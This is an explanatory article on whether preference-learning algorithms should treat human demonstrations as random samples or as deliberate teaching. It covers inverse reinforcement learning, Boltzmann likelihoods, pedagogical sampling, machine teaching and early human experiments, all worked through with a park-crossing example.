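# Should Preference Learning Treat Human Demonstrations as Random Samples or as Deliberate Teaching?

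## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from evidence such as their actions, choices and ratings. This evidence is rarely conclusive by itself. Suppose a robot has to cross a park and first watches a person cross it by a paved path instead of the lawn. The robot already knows that pavement is fine, but it knows nothing about the grass. The person may have kept off the grass because it is forbidden, or the grass may be fine too and the person just happened to take the path.

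The example comes from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), and it is difficult because the robot cannot see how the person chose the route. Someone on the way to work picks a route for their own convenience. Someone who knows that the robot is watching, and wants it to learn the rules of the park, may pick the route that makes those rules clearest. Both can take the same route, but it carries different information in each case. A learner that makes the random-sampling assumption treats the walk as a noisy sample of someone crossing a park without considering an observer, while one that makes the teaching assumption treats it as a walk chosen to inform an observer.

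### Rewards, policies and action values

Both assumptions can be stated exactly using a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task that unfolds step by step. At each step the world is in some *state* (here, where the person stands) and the person takes an *action* (a step in some direction), which leads to a new state. A *reward function* R represents what the person wants by scoring states or actions. In the park, it might give the far gate a positive score and, if the grass is forbidden, give every patch of lawn a negative score. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

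A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that someone can expect from there on. Most of what follows needs a slightly different quantity, the *action value* Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible ever after:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

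Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the best value attainable from it. Q therefore includes later rewards as well as the immediate one. A first step onto the pavement may have a high action value even if it earns no immediate reward, because it leads to the gate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) begins with observed behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because nothing the person does could then be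 a mistake. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb, preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies.

More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the reward stays unidentifiable even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour. Their solution applies to a class of policies with built-in randomness, and it needs demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) does not try to recover the true reward and seeks only a policy that performs about as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward. That is enough for copying a skill but less useful for learning what the person wants.

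### The likelihood model

In 2007 came the approach on which the rest of the argument depends. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept every candidate reward function in play and gave each a probability. To do that, a learner needs to know how probable the observed behaviour would be if a given reward function were the true one. This is the *likelihood model*, and the usual choice for it is the Boltzmann rule:

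P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in state s. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but the person still takes worse ones at a rate that depends on β, often called the rationality parameter. At β = 0, the person picks among the actions with equal probability. As β grows without limit, the person takes only the best action, or splits evenly between actions that tie for best. If the person has two actions to choose from and their values differ by 1, the person takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 95 per cent with β = 3.

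Researchers use the Boltzmann rule largely because it is convenient and because psychologists and economists used it long before roboticists did, but there is also a principled case for it. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) consider a person who settles for good enough, so that their choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the maximum entropy, which means it assumes no further pattern. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. The derivation depends on this description being accurate. If people's errors have a further pattern, the rule leaves it out.

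Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood model round:

P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) P(R) / Σ P(behaviour | R′) P(R′)

P(R) is the prior, the learner's belief about the reward before it sees anything, and the sum runs over all candidate reward functions R′. The left-hand side is the posterior, the belief afterwards. To get the probability of a whole path, the learner multiplies the probabilities of its actions. Ramachandran and Amir state that this requires the person to be trying to collect as much reward as they can and to follow a stationary policy, meaning one that does not change in response to what happened earlier. A teacher who changes the next demonstration because the pupil misunderstood the last one violates the second condition.

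Whatever the learner assumes about why a person acted as they did has to enter Bayes' rule through the likelihood, P(behaviour | R). Two learners can therefore watch the same walk, start from the same prior and apply the rule correctly, yet reach different beliefs because their likelihood models differ. Most IRL models assume that the person is simply doing the task. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) emphasised that the field typically didn't consider that experts might be showing someone how to do it.

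People may use a similar calculation to infer goals and beliefs from each other's actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models this as Bayesian inference over a planner, which is close to IRL with a human as the observer.

### The park, read literally

The park is small enough to work through by hand. There are two hypotheses, that the grass is allowed and that it is forbidden, and the robot starts with probability 1/2 on each. A *literal demonstrator* is a person who simply does the task. If the grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good, and the Boltzmann rule gives each of them probability 1/2 whatever the value of β. If the grass is forbidden, the literal demonstrator always takes the pavement. (Strictly, this is the limit in which the penalty is large compared with the noise.)

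A *literal learner* is one that makes the random-sampling assumption, so these are the numbers it puts into Bayes' rule. On seeing the person take the pavement, it computes

P(forbidden | pavement) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

When the learner sees the person cross the grass, it computes a probability of zero that the grass is forbidden. Seeing the person take the pavement is much weaker evidence. It only doubles the odds of a ban, because someone allowed on the grass would have taken the pavement half the time anyway.

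The learner is certain after seeing the person walk on grass because it assumes that people always avoid a forbidden lawn. If β times the penalty is 3 instead, the person occasionally slips and walks on a forbidden lawn about 5 per cent of the time. After seeing the person take the pavement, the learner then gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.66, almost the same as under the earlier assumption. After seeing the person walk on the grass, it gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.09 rather than zero.

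Each further pavement crossing doubles the odds again, so the literal learner's probability rises to 4/5 after two crossings, 8/9 after three and 32/33 after five. This arithmetic assumes that the crossings are independent draws. If a commuter chose a route years ago and has followed it out of habit ever since, five crossings are much closer to one draw than to five, and a learner that counts them as five will assign far too high a probability to its conclusion.

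The robot has to act on these degrees of belief. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner minimises its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the *average* reward function under its posterior. Suppose crossing the lawn would save the robot 1 unit of effort on its own errand, and walking on forbidden grass carries a penalty of 2. Before the robot has watched anybody, its expected gain from crossing the lawn is 1 − (1/2 × 2) = 0, so it has no reason to prefer either route. After it watches one pavement crossing, the expected gain is 1 − (2/3 × 2) = −1/3, so it should stay on the path.

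### What "random" means here

Calling a demonstration a "random sample" means that it is drawn from a noisily optimal policy, not that the behaviour is aimless. The literal demonstrator is heading for the gate and will usually get there efficiently. The randomness is in which of the good routes they take and in the occasional lapse.

The rule also does not describe someone who is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality captures a failure to fully optimise the true reward, but is not itself a model of learning or exploration. A newcomer who wanders onto the lawn to see where it leads is therefore neither a literal demonstrator nor a teacher. Ramachandran and Amir exclude such people by assumption.

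Even if the learner assumes that walkers are purposeful, it has to decide whether noise enters at each step, as in the formula above, or once, over whole paths. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies it over whole paths, so that paths with equal reward are equally likely and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The paper illustrates the difference with three equally good paths between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Noise over whole paths gives each a probability of one third. Noise at each step gives 50 per cent to the path that branches off alone and 25 per cent to each of the others, although a walker has no reason to prefer the one that branches off.

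Whether the noise applies at each step or over whole paths changes what the robot concludes in the park. Suppose two equally good tracks cross the lawn, both starting at the same fork. With noise at each step, a person who is allowed on the grass still takes the pavement half the time, and the posterior for "forbidden" stays at 2/3. With noise over whole paths, that person takes the pavement only a third of the time, so a pavement crossing is stronger evidence and the posterior rises to 3/4. Both learners assume random sampling, but they differ on whether the sample is a single step or a whole path.

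Ziebart and colleagues compared the path-level and step-level models on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The data covered twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The path-level model's likeliest route overlapped with the driver's actual route over 78.8 per cent of the distance, against 77.3 per cent for the step-level model. It matched at least 90 per cent of the actual route on 53.0 per cent of trips, against 50.4 per cent. The gains are modest but statistically significant. The setting also suits the random-sampling assumption about as well as any could, since taxi drivers at work have little reason to choose their turns to teach a computer.

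The learner must also choose which alternatives to include in the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which sums over everything the person could have done instead. Demonstrations don't come with a list of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong list can spoil the inference. If a hedge hid the lawn from the person, they would have taken the pavement under either hypothesis, so the correct posterior is the prior, 1/2. A robot that assumes they saw the lawn and chose not to cross it will wrongly infer 2/3, even though the person wasn't teaching.

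### From demonstrations to reward models

The same formula applies to much more than walking. Jeon and colleagues use it to interpret corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off, each as a roughly rational choice from some set of options. People convey some of this information on purpose and much of it without meaning to. Shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence that somebody wanted them there, though whoever lined them up probably did not mean to inform a robot. A comparison is the simplest case, because the person chooses between two options and sees both.

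Comparisons are also the main training data for *reward models*, networks that predict how people would score an output and that developers use to train language models. No one can write down a reward function for a helpful answer, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Usually, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train the network to score the preferred responses higher, using the Bradley-Terry model, which amounts to the Boltzmann rule with two options. Developers then freeze the network and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from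 human feedback (RLHF), and Sun and van der Schaar class it as a form of IRL because it infers an objective from what people do. RLHF also uses the same likelihood model. According to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, β is typically still a fixed constant, as though every annotator were equally reliable on every question and made only random errors.

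### Four pairings

A person may instead act with the observer in mind. Milli and Dragan define a *pedagogic demonstrator* as someone who chooses behaviour to show a literal learner what the reward is. In the park, if walking on the grass is allowed, this person always does it, because no other route would show that it is allowed. A *pragmatic learner*, which Milli and Dragan call the pedagogic robot, makes the teaching assumption, so it expects a pedagogic demonstrator. The two kinds of person and two kinds of learner give four pairings.

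| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal demonstrator** | The assumption fits | The learner concludes too much |
| **Pedagogic demonstrator** | The learner concludes too little | The assumption fits |

In the off-diagonal cells, the learner's likelihood model doesn't match how the person behaves, a problem called *misspecification*. A literal learner that watches a teacher keep to the pavement is only 2/3 confident that the grass is banned. It could have been sure, because a teacher who was allowed on the grass would have used it. A pragmatic learner that watches a commuter do the same becomes sure of a ban on weak evidence. More levels are possible. A demonstrator could teach with a pragmatic learner in mind, a more sophisticated learner could expect that, and so on. Each extra level requires the learner to make one more correct assumption about how the person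 thinks.

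## How a learner reads examples that were chosen to teach

A pragmatic learner needs a likelihood model for a demonstrator who is trying to inform it, and the Boltzmann rule doesn't supply one. Psychologists found a formula for a simpler kind of teaching, in which a teacher gives examples of a concept and a learner guesses the concept. This setting has no routes or rewards, so it is easier to see what the teaching assumption does.

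### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

Suppose someone has in mind a rule about the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and a learner finds out that 10, 20 and 30 all satisfy it. The rule could be "multiples of 10" or "even numbers", and how far the learner should favour one over the other depends on how those three numbers were selected. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three possibilities.

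In *weak sampling*, someone picks the examples without regard to the concept, then labels them as inside or outside it. A friend might draw 10, 20 and 30 from a bag that holds all hundred numbers, and hear "yes" each time. The friend was equally likely to draw those numbers whichever rule is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the learner's odds between the two rules don't change.

In *strong sampling*, the examples are random draws from inside the concept. There are 10 multiples of 10 up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so any particular multiple of 10 comes up with probability 1/10 under one rule and 1/50 under the other. For three independent draws, the ratio is

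(1/10)³ / (1/50)³ = 5³ = 125

A learner that started with equal belief in the two rules now gives "multiples of 10" a probability of 125/126, or about 0.99, because three random draws from the even numbers would rarely all end in zero. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, calls this the size principle. Examples favor smaller concepts over larger ones that also fit, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

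*The Number Game & the Size Principle*, a course text, works through a version with seven candidate rules on the numbers 1 to 30. A learner that assumes strong sampling gives "multiples of 10" a probability of 0.625 after seeing only the number 10, and 0.99 after seeing 10, 20 and 30. A learner that assumes weak sampling is left with "multiples of 10", "even numbers" and "all numbers" as equally probable, and seeing more multiples of 10 would not change that.

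The evidence on whether people apply the size principle is mixed. Tenenbaum had eight people play the number game and found that a model with the size principle matched their judgments better than one without it (R² of 0.91 against 0.74). *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) used a larger public data set, with 255 sets of examples, and found that the version that ignored size came slightly closer to people's answers than the standard model (average divergence of 0.33 against 0.36).

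The literal learner in the park already uses a form of strong sampling. A ban leaves one good route instead of two, so a pavement crossing favours a ban by 2 to 1. The number 10 favours "multiples of 10" by 5 to 1 for the same reason.

In *pedagogical sampling*, a teacher who knows the concept picks examples that will lead the learner to it. Ho and colleagues contrast this with random sampling, using the concept "even numbers". Random sampling with replacement is as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. A teacher would avoid 2, 2, 2 because a learner would probably take it to mean "the number 2". The probability that a teacher picks an example therefore depends on both the true concept and the other concepts the learner might confuse with it.

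### The teacher and learner equations

Shafto and colleagues express this as two equations, where h is a hypothesis about the concept and d is the data that the teacher presents:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

The teacher favours data that would make the learner believe strongly in the true hypothesis. The learner applies Bayes' rule as usual, using the probability that the teacher would choose the data under each hypothesis as the likelihood.

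The parameter α sets how selective the teacher is. As α grows without limit, the teacher uses only the data that work best. At α = 1, the value Shafto and colleagues use throughout their study, the teacher picks data in proportion to how strongly they would make the learner believe the hypothesis being taught. As α falls to 0, the teacher picks evenly among all the data that fit the hypothesis, so random sampling is a special case of the model. Shafto and colleagues prefer a finite α because a teacher seldom knows exactly what the learner believes, which makes data that are good for many learners a safer choice than data that are perfect for one imagined learner.

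Each equation contains the other's result, so neither can be solved alone. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude from them, work out what a teacher would pick for that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The equations describe where this reasoning ends up, and Shafto and colleagues don't suggest that people go through these rounds in their heads.

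The starting point matters because the equations usually have several solutions. For example, a teacher and a learner could agree that the number 7 stands for "even numbers", and this agreement would satisfy both equations if both kept to it. Starting from random sampling rules this out because 7 is not even, so its probability under "even numbers" begins at zero and stays there in every later round. Such private codes are called collusion in the formal theory of teaching, and according to *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching* (2023), the models in that field differ mainly in the restrictions they use to prevent it. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) avoids collusion by stopping early, after the student has trained on random examples and the teacher has optimised against that fixed student.

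### Why omissions become evidence

The effect on the learner shows up even with a single number. Suppose the only example is 10, and take one round of the equations with α = 1 and equal priors. A learner that assumes strong sampling would respond to any multiple of 10 by giving "even numbers" a probability of 1/6. It would respond to any of the other 40 even numbers by becoming certain of "even numbers". A teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" therefore picks 10 with probability

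(1/6) / (10 × 1/6 + 40 × 1) = 1/250

A teacher who wants to convey "multiples of 10" has ten equally good examples and picks the number 10 with probability 1/10. The likelihood ratio is then 25 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for random draws. If the teacher picks 10, 20 and 30 as a set, the ratio is 15,625 to 1, compared with 125 to 1 for random draws. In both cases, assuming that a teacher chose the examples squares the ratio.

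The learner has seen the same numbers as before, but gets extra evidence from the numbers the teacher left out. Someone teaching "even numbers" could have settled the question by saying 46, so the learner treats the absence of 46 as evidence against "even numbers". That absence is much weaker evidence under random sampling, because nobody chose the numbers to make the concept clear.

Omissions can also matter when no single example is decisive. Shafto and colleagues work through a small game in which the concept is a segment of a line and the teacher labels two points as inside or outside it. If the line has three cells and the teacher labels the left and middle ones as inside, the segment must cover either those two cells or the whole line. The two possibilities would be equally likely if the teacher had chosen which cells to label at random. But a teacher with the whole line in mind would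 have done better to label both ends, since only the whole line contains both. With α = 1, that teacher labels the two ends half the time, and the left and middle cells only a quarter of the time. For a teacher with the two-cell segment in mind, every pair of cells is equally informative, so that teacher labels the left and middle cells a third of the time. The learner should therefore give the shorter segment a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4) = 4/7, a modest shift from 1/2.

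The shift is much larger for rectangles on a board. When teachers mark two points inside the rectangle, the model predicts that they will mark opposite corners and that learners will infer the smallest rectangle that contains both points. A learner that assumes random points needs six particular examples to be certain of the rectangle, two inside it and four just outside, and may wait a long time to see them. Shafto and colleagues had people play this game as teachers and as learners, and the results are covered with the other evidence on how people teach.

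This reasoning works only if the learner knows what the teacher was trying to rule out. Using the model requires specifying the possible concepts, the available examples, a prior that teacher and learner share, and a starting distribution. If the teacher never imagined that the learner might be considering "even numbers", they had no reason to choose examples with that rule in mind, and the absence of 46 is no more informative than it would be in a random sample. The teacher's choices also depend on how well they think the learner can tell examples apart. When neighbouring examples are hard to distinguish, the model predicts that teachers will avoid the boundary of a concept and pick clear cases well inside it.

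Teaching may also change the prior, which is how plausible the learner finds each hypothesis before seeing any examples. Shafto and colleagues discuss a theory that children expect adults who are teaching them to convey something general, such as what a kind of container is for, rather than where a toy is today. The sampling equations omit this effect because they deal only with the likelihood.

### From examples to demonstrations

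A demonstration, unlike an example, also gets something done. Someone who wants a light on will press the switch that turns it on. An observer learns something from that, but the person had no reason to pick an action that separates one theory of the wiring from another. Ho and colleagues (2016) extended the teaching equations to this setting by replacing the concept with a reward function and the example with a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Their algorithm has three stages.

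1. **Doing.** For each candidate reward function R, compute the action values and the Boltzmann policy that follows from them. List every trajectory j that is no longer than some maximum length and that at least one of these policies would produce with more than some minimum probability. P_doing(j | R) is the product of the probabilities of the trajectory's steps.

2. **Observing.** Work out what a literal learner would believe after each trajectory. With equal priors, P_observing(R | j) = P_doing(j | R) / Σ P_doing(j | R′).

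3. **Showing.** Choose among the trajectories according to the belief they would produce: P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α, where the sum runs over the trajectories on the list.

The doing distribution describes a literal demonstrator, the observing step describes a literal learner, and the showing distribution describes a pedagogic demonstrator who has that learner in mind. The algorithm stops after this one round, but a pragmatic learner can apply Bayes' rule once more, using P_showing as the likelihood.

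### Telling routes, detours and loops

The model predicts that people who are demonstrating a route will prefer one that is hard to mistake for a route to another goal. Suppose a walker starts in the middle of the near side of a small park, with one gate in the far left corner and another in the far right. The walker can reach the left gate by going left and then up, or up and then left. The two routes are the same length, and someone who is only trying to reach the left gate takes each equally often. But going up first is also a sensible way to start towards the right gate, so the model predicts that someone demonstrating the route to the left gate will prefer to go left first.

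Suppose walkers make a wrong turn with probability 0.1 whenever one is available and otherwise split evenly between the good options. A walker bound for the left gate takes either route with probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. A walker bound for the right gate reaches the left gate by going up and then left with probability 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, and by going left and then up with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A literal learner that sees the whole walk therefore gives the left gate a probability of 0.90 after the up-first route and 0.98 after the left-first route. A pedagogic demonstrator with α = 1 only slightly prefers going left first (49 per cent against 45), while one with α = 10 goes left first about 69 per cent of the time. For a small grid with two goals, Ho and colleagues prove that the route less likely under the wrong goal is always the better one for showing the right goal, even though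 both routes end at the right place.

When the reward depends on the type of ground, a demonstrator may take detours to show which types are safe. Ho and colleagues consider a grid with white tiles, which are known to be safe, and tiles in three other colours. Each of these colours may be safe or may cost points, so there are eight possible reward functions. Someone just doing the task takes an efficient path to the goal, which may touch one colour or none. The model predicts that someone demonstrating the task will take a roundabout path through every safe colour and stay on coloured tiles even when white ones are available. If the path visits orange and purple but avoids blue, a pragmatic learner has good reason to think blue costs points.

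The oddest prediction is that a demonstrator may loop, stepping onto a safe coloured tile, stepping back and doing it again, or circling between two safe colours. Repeating a step keeps adding evidence because the literal learner multiplies the probabilities of the steps as though they were independent. In the park example, if people slip onto a forbidden lawn 5 per cent of the time, a second independent step onto the grass lowers the literal learner's belief in a ban from 0.09 to less than 0.01. Looping is worthwhile when the steps back into position don't suggest some other reward and the extra distance carries only a small penalty.

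### Giving the demonstration a price

In the 2016 showing formula, the demonstrator's own reward affects the choice only through what the observer would infer. As a result, with the same 5 per cent slip rate and α = 1, a pedagogic demonstrator who is not allowed on the grass walks on it about 12 per cent of the time, more often than someone with no interest in teaching. Setting α to 0 makes the demonstrator pick evenly from the whole list of trajectories, good and bad, rather than return to simply doing the task.

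Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, removed these problems by making information one of the things the demonstrator wants. The person plans as usual, but each step earns a bonus for raising the observer's belief in the true reward function. If b(R) is that belief before the step and b′(R) the belief after it, the action value becomes

Q(s, b, a) = expected value of [ R(s′) + κ (b′(R) − b(R)) + γ V(s′, b′) ]

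The weight κ sets how much the person cares about informing the observer. At κ = 0 the bonus disappears and the person just does the task. The state also includes the observer's belief, so the best action depends on what the observer already knows as well as on the person's location.

Each bonus is a change in belief, so if we ignore discounting, the bonuses along a path add up to the final belief minus the initial one. This limits the total bonus from teaching. Ho and colleagues set κ to 10 in their simulations of the coloured grid and had the observer start with a belief of 1/8 in each reward function. Convincing the observer completely is then worth at most 10 × 7/8 = 8.75 points, slightly less than the 10 points for reaching the goal. Repeated loops also stop being worthwhile once the observer is nearly sure.

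The two versions make different predictions when teaching means giving up a lot of reward. Suppose grass is allowed but reaching the lawn takes a detour, and let β = 1, α = 1 and κ = 3. If the detour reduces reward by 1 unit, someone who is just crossing the park takes it 27 per cent of the time. The 2016 model predicts 70 per cent for a demonstrator, and the version with a bonus predicts 68. If the detour reduces reward by 5 units, the 2016 model still predicts 67 per cent, but the bonus version predicts only 3 per cent, because the value of the lesson no longer makes up for the lost reward. A pragmatic learner that relies on the 2016 formula would treat the person's failure to make that long detour as evidence of a ban, while a learner that accounts for the lost reward would treat it as very weak evidence.

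### The park, read as a lesson

In the original park the two routes cost the same, so the simpler formula is enough. If the person takes the pavement, the literal learner gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3, and if the person crosses the grass, it gives "allowed" a probability of 1. With α = 1, a pedagogic demonstrator who is allowed on the grass therefore crosses it with probability

1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4

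and takes the pavement with probability 1/4. If the grass is forbidden, the demonstrator always takes the pavement. A pragmatic learner that sees a pavement crossing then computes

P(forbidden | pavement) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 4/5

The literal learner got 2/3 from the same walk. For other values of α, the pragmatic learner's answer is (3^α + 1) / (3^α + 2).

| α | Chance that a demonstrator who is allowed on the grass crosses it | Belief in a ban after one pavement crossing |
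|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row represents Milli and Dragan's pedagogic demonstrator. A learner can be certain of a ban after seeing one pavement crossing only if it assumes that the teacher always gives a clear example when one is available.

More rounds of reasoning strengthen the learner's belief in a ban, as a larger α does. If the demonstrator expects a pragmatic learner, and the next learner takes that into account, the belief rises from 4/5 to 6/7 with α still at 1. Another round raises it to 8/9, and with further rounds it approaches 1. Shafto and colleagues' equations describe full convergence, at which point the pavement is an unambiguous signal of a ban.

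The gap between 0.67 and 0.80 can change what the robot does. Suppose crossing the lawn would save the robot 1.5 units of effort, and walking on forbidden grass carries a penalty of 2. The literal learner expects to gain 1.5 − (2/3 × 2) ≈ 0.17 by crossing, so it crosses. The pragmatic learner expects 1.5 − (0.8 × 2) = −0.1, a loss, so it keeps to the path.

The figure of 0.80 also depends on what the person thinks the robot is uncertain about. Someone who believes the robot only needs to learn which gate to use will head for the right gate by whichever route is convenient, so their choice of route isn't meant to teach anything about the grass. The correct belief after a pavement crossing is then 2/3 again. A robot that accounts for being taught, but not for what the person is trying to teach, would get this wrong.

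### Machine teaching

Computer scientists study the choice of examples in *machine teaching*. The teacher knows the target and the learner's algorithm, and computes the best training set, usually the smallest, that will bring that learner to the target. This produces one particular set, whereas the psychologists' model gives a probability for every set the teacher might choose. The learner normally uses a standard algorithm that doesn't account for its data having been selected.

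In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) looked for the fewest demonstrations from which a standard IRL learner would recover a reward function good enough to produce a policy that does as well as the teacher's. They judged the learner by its policy because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

Their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the colours of cells in a grid. Whenever the teacher takes action a in a state where b was also possible, the learner can conclude that a is at least as good as b. Each such comparison rules out some of the possible weights:

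w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here w is the vector of weights, and μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature when the teacher takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Each comparison divides the space of weights along a flat boundary and rules out one side. The weights that satisfy every comparison from the teacher's complete policy are those under which that policy is optimal. A set of demonstrations is sufficient if its comparisons alone leave the same region of weights.

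Finding the smallest sufficient set of demonstrations is then a set cover problem, in which the goal is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. Here the items are the cuts that matter, and each demonstration covers some of them. Brown and Niekum's algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most cuts not yet covered. This greedy procedure is fast but only approximates the smallest set.

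An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the surviving region, which it estimates by random sampling. In a comparison on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, this algorithm stopped too soon. Even with ten million samples, it chose 8.5 state-action pairs on average, took almost three hours, and left the learner acting wrongly in 19 per cent of states. The set-cover method chose 17.2 pairs on average in about a second and left the learner acting wrongly in 0.7 per cent of states.

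This teacher's demonstrations always follow the optimal policy, whereas the demonstrators in Ho and colleagues' models can behave inefficiently. The teacher mainly chooses where to start. Brown and Niekum give an example with six cells, one of them grey. A demonstration from one starting cell shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally good. A single demonstration from the top right corner, where the optimal path avoids the grey cell, conveys everything the complete policy would.

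In the park, the teacher can likewise start at a point where cutting across the lawn would save 1 unit of effort, rather than where the two routes are equally good, and then walk round the lawn. With β = 3, a person who was allowed on the grass would pass up that shortcut only about 5 per cent of the time. After one such walk, the literal learner gives a ban a probability of 0.95, compared with the pragmatic learner's 0.80 for the uninformative starting point. So a well-chosen demonstration can teach a learner a lot even when the learner assumes it was sampled at random.

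A teacher can do better still by watching the learner's progress. A driving instructor who sees a pupil struggle with parking, for example, will demonstrate parking next. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework in which the teacher looks at the learner's current policy, picks a demonstration, lets the learner update and looks again. If the teacher knows the learner's update rule and has a rich enough set of demonstrations to choose from, the number needed to bring the learner's parameters close to the target grows only logarithmically with the precision required. The learner still treats each demonstration as ordinary behaviour. Games in which the machine also acts, and the person plans around its actions, need further analysis.

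### A learner that expects the best lesson

Brown and Niekum also turned their teaching algorithm into a likelihood model. Their learner, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look both optimal and informative:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R)

D is the whole set of demonstrations, and the product on the right is the usual Boltzmann likelihood. To find the gap for a candidate reward R, the learner works out what a good teacher would have shown if R were true. It runs the set-cover algorithm for R, takes as many of the resulting demonstrations as it has received, and scores them by how closely their cuts match the full set of cuts for R. It scores the demonstrations it was given in the same way, and the gap is the difference between the two scores. The parameter λ expresses how confident the learner is that the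 demonstrations are informative, so its role is similar to that of α. At λ = 0, the learner is an ordinary Bayesian IRL learner.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a row of states in three colours, orange, white and black, and a single short demonstration. Several policies are consistent with it, and ordinary Bayesian IRL gives them the same likelihood. BIO-IRL favours the policy under which orange and black are equally good and both better than white. If black had been the best colour, a good teacher would have started at the far left and walked to the right-hand end. The demonstrator didn't, and BIO-IRL treats the omission as evidence, as the pragmatic learner in the number game does with the missing 46.

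In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, with 50 randomly generated reward functions, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. However, the demonstrations came from the set-cover algorithm, which BIO-IRL assumes its teacher uses, so the experiment shows how much a learner can gain when its teaching assumption is exactly right. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) came somewhat closer to ordinary conditions by using examples that people had chosen to teach concepts. There too, a learner that assumed a helpful teacher outperformed one that did not. But those were labelled examples, and a person who demonstrates a task has to complete it while teaching it.

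## Do people demonstrate selectively, and do observers expect it?

The teaching assumption describes how people behave, so experiments can test it. If it is right, people who want an observer to learn something will act differently from people who only want to finish the task, and the differences will match the showing model's predictions. Human observers are worth testing too, because people mostly practice demonstrating to each other. Someone used to observers who notice omissions may leave out steps that a literal learner would need to see.

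### Telling routes

Ho and colleagues ran their first test in 2016 on a small grid with three possible goals. Each of the 59 people in the analysis began as a learner, searching for the reward without any hint of where it was. The researchers then told some of them which goal held the reward and paid them for reaching it. They told the others to show a partner where the reward was, and said their bonus would depend on how well the partner did.

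For two of the goals, one route gave a clearer sign of the goal than the other, as with the left gate in the park. Over three trials per goal, people took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times when showing and 1.05 times when just doing the task.

With the instruction, people chose the more informative route in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 35 per cent without it. The instruction clearly changed what they did, but they still chose the less informative route about two times in five. They may have thought the choice hardly mattered, because reaching the goal reveals its location whatever the route. If a teacher in the park were equally selective and crossed a permitted lawn 61 per cent of the time, seeing them take the pavement once would justify a belief of 1 / (1 + 0.39) = 0.72 that crossing the lawn is banned. This is much closer to the literal learner's 0.67 than to the certainty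 of a learner that expects a perfect teacher.

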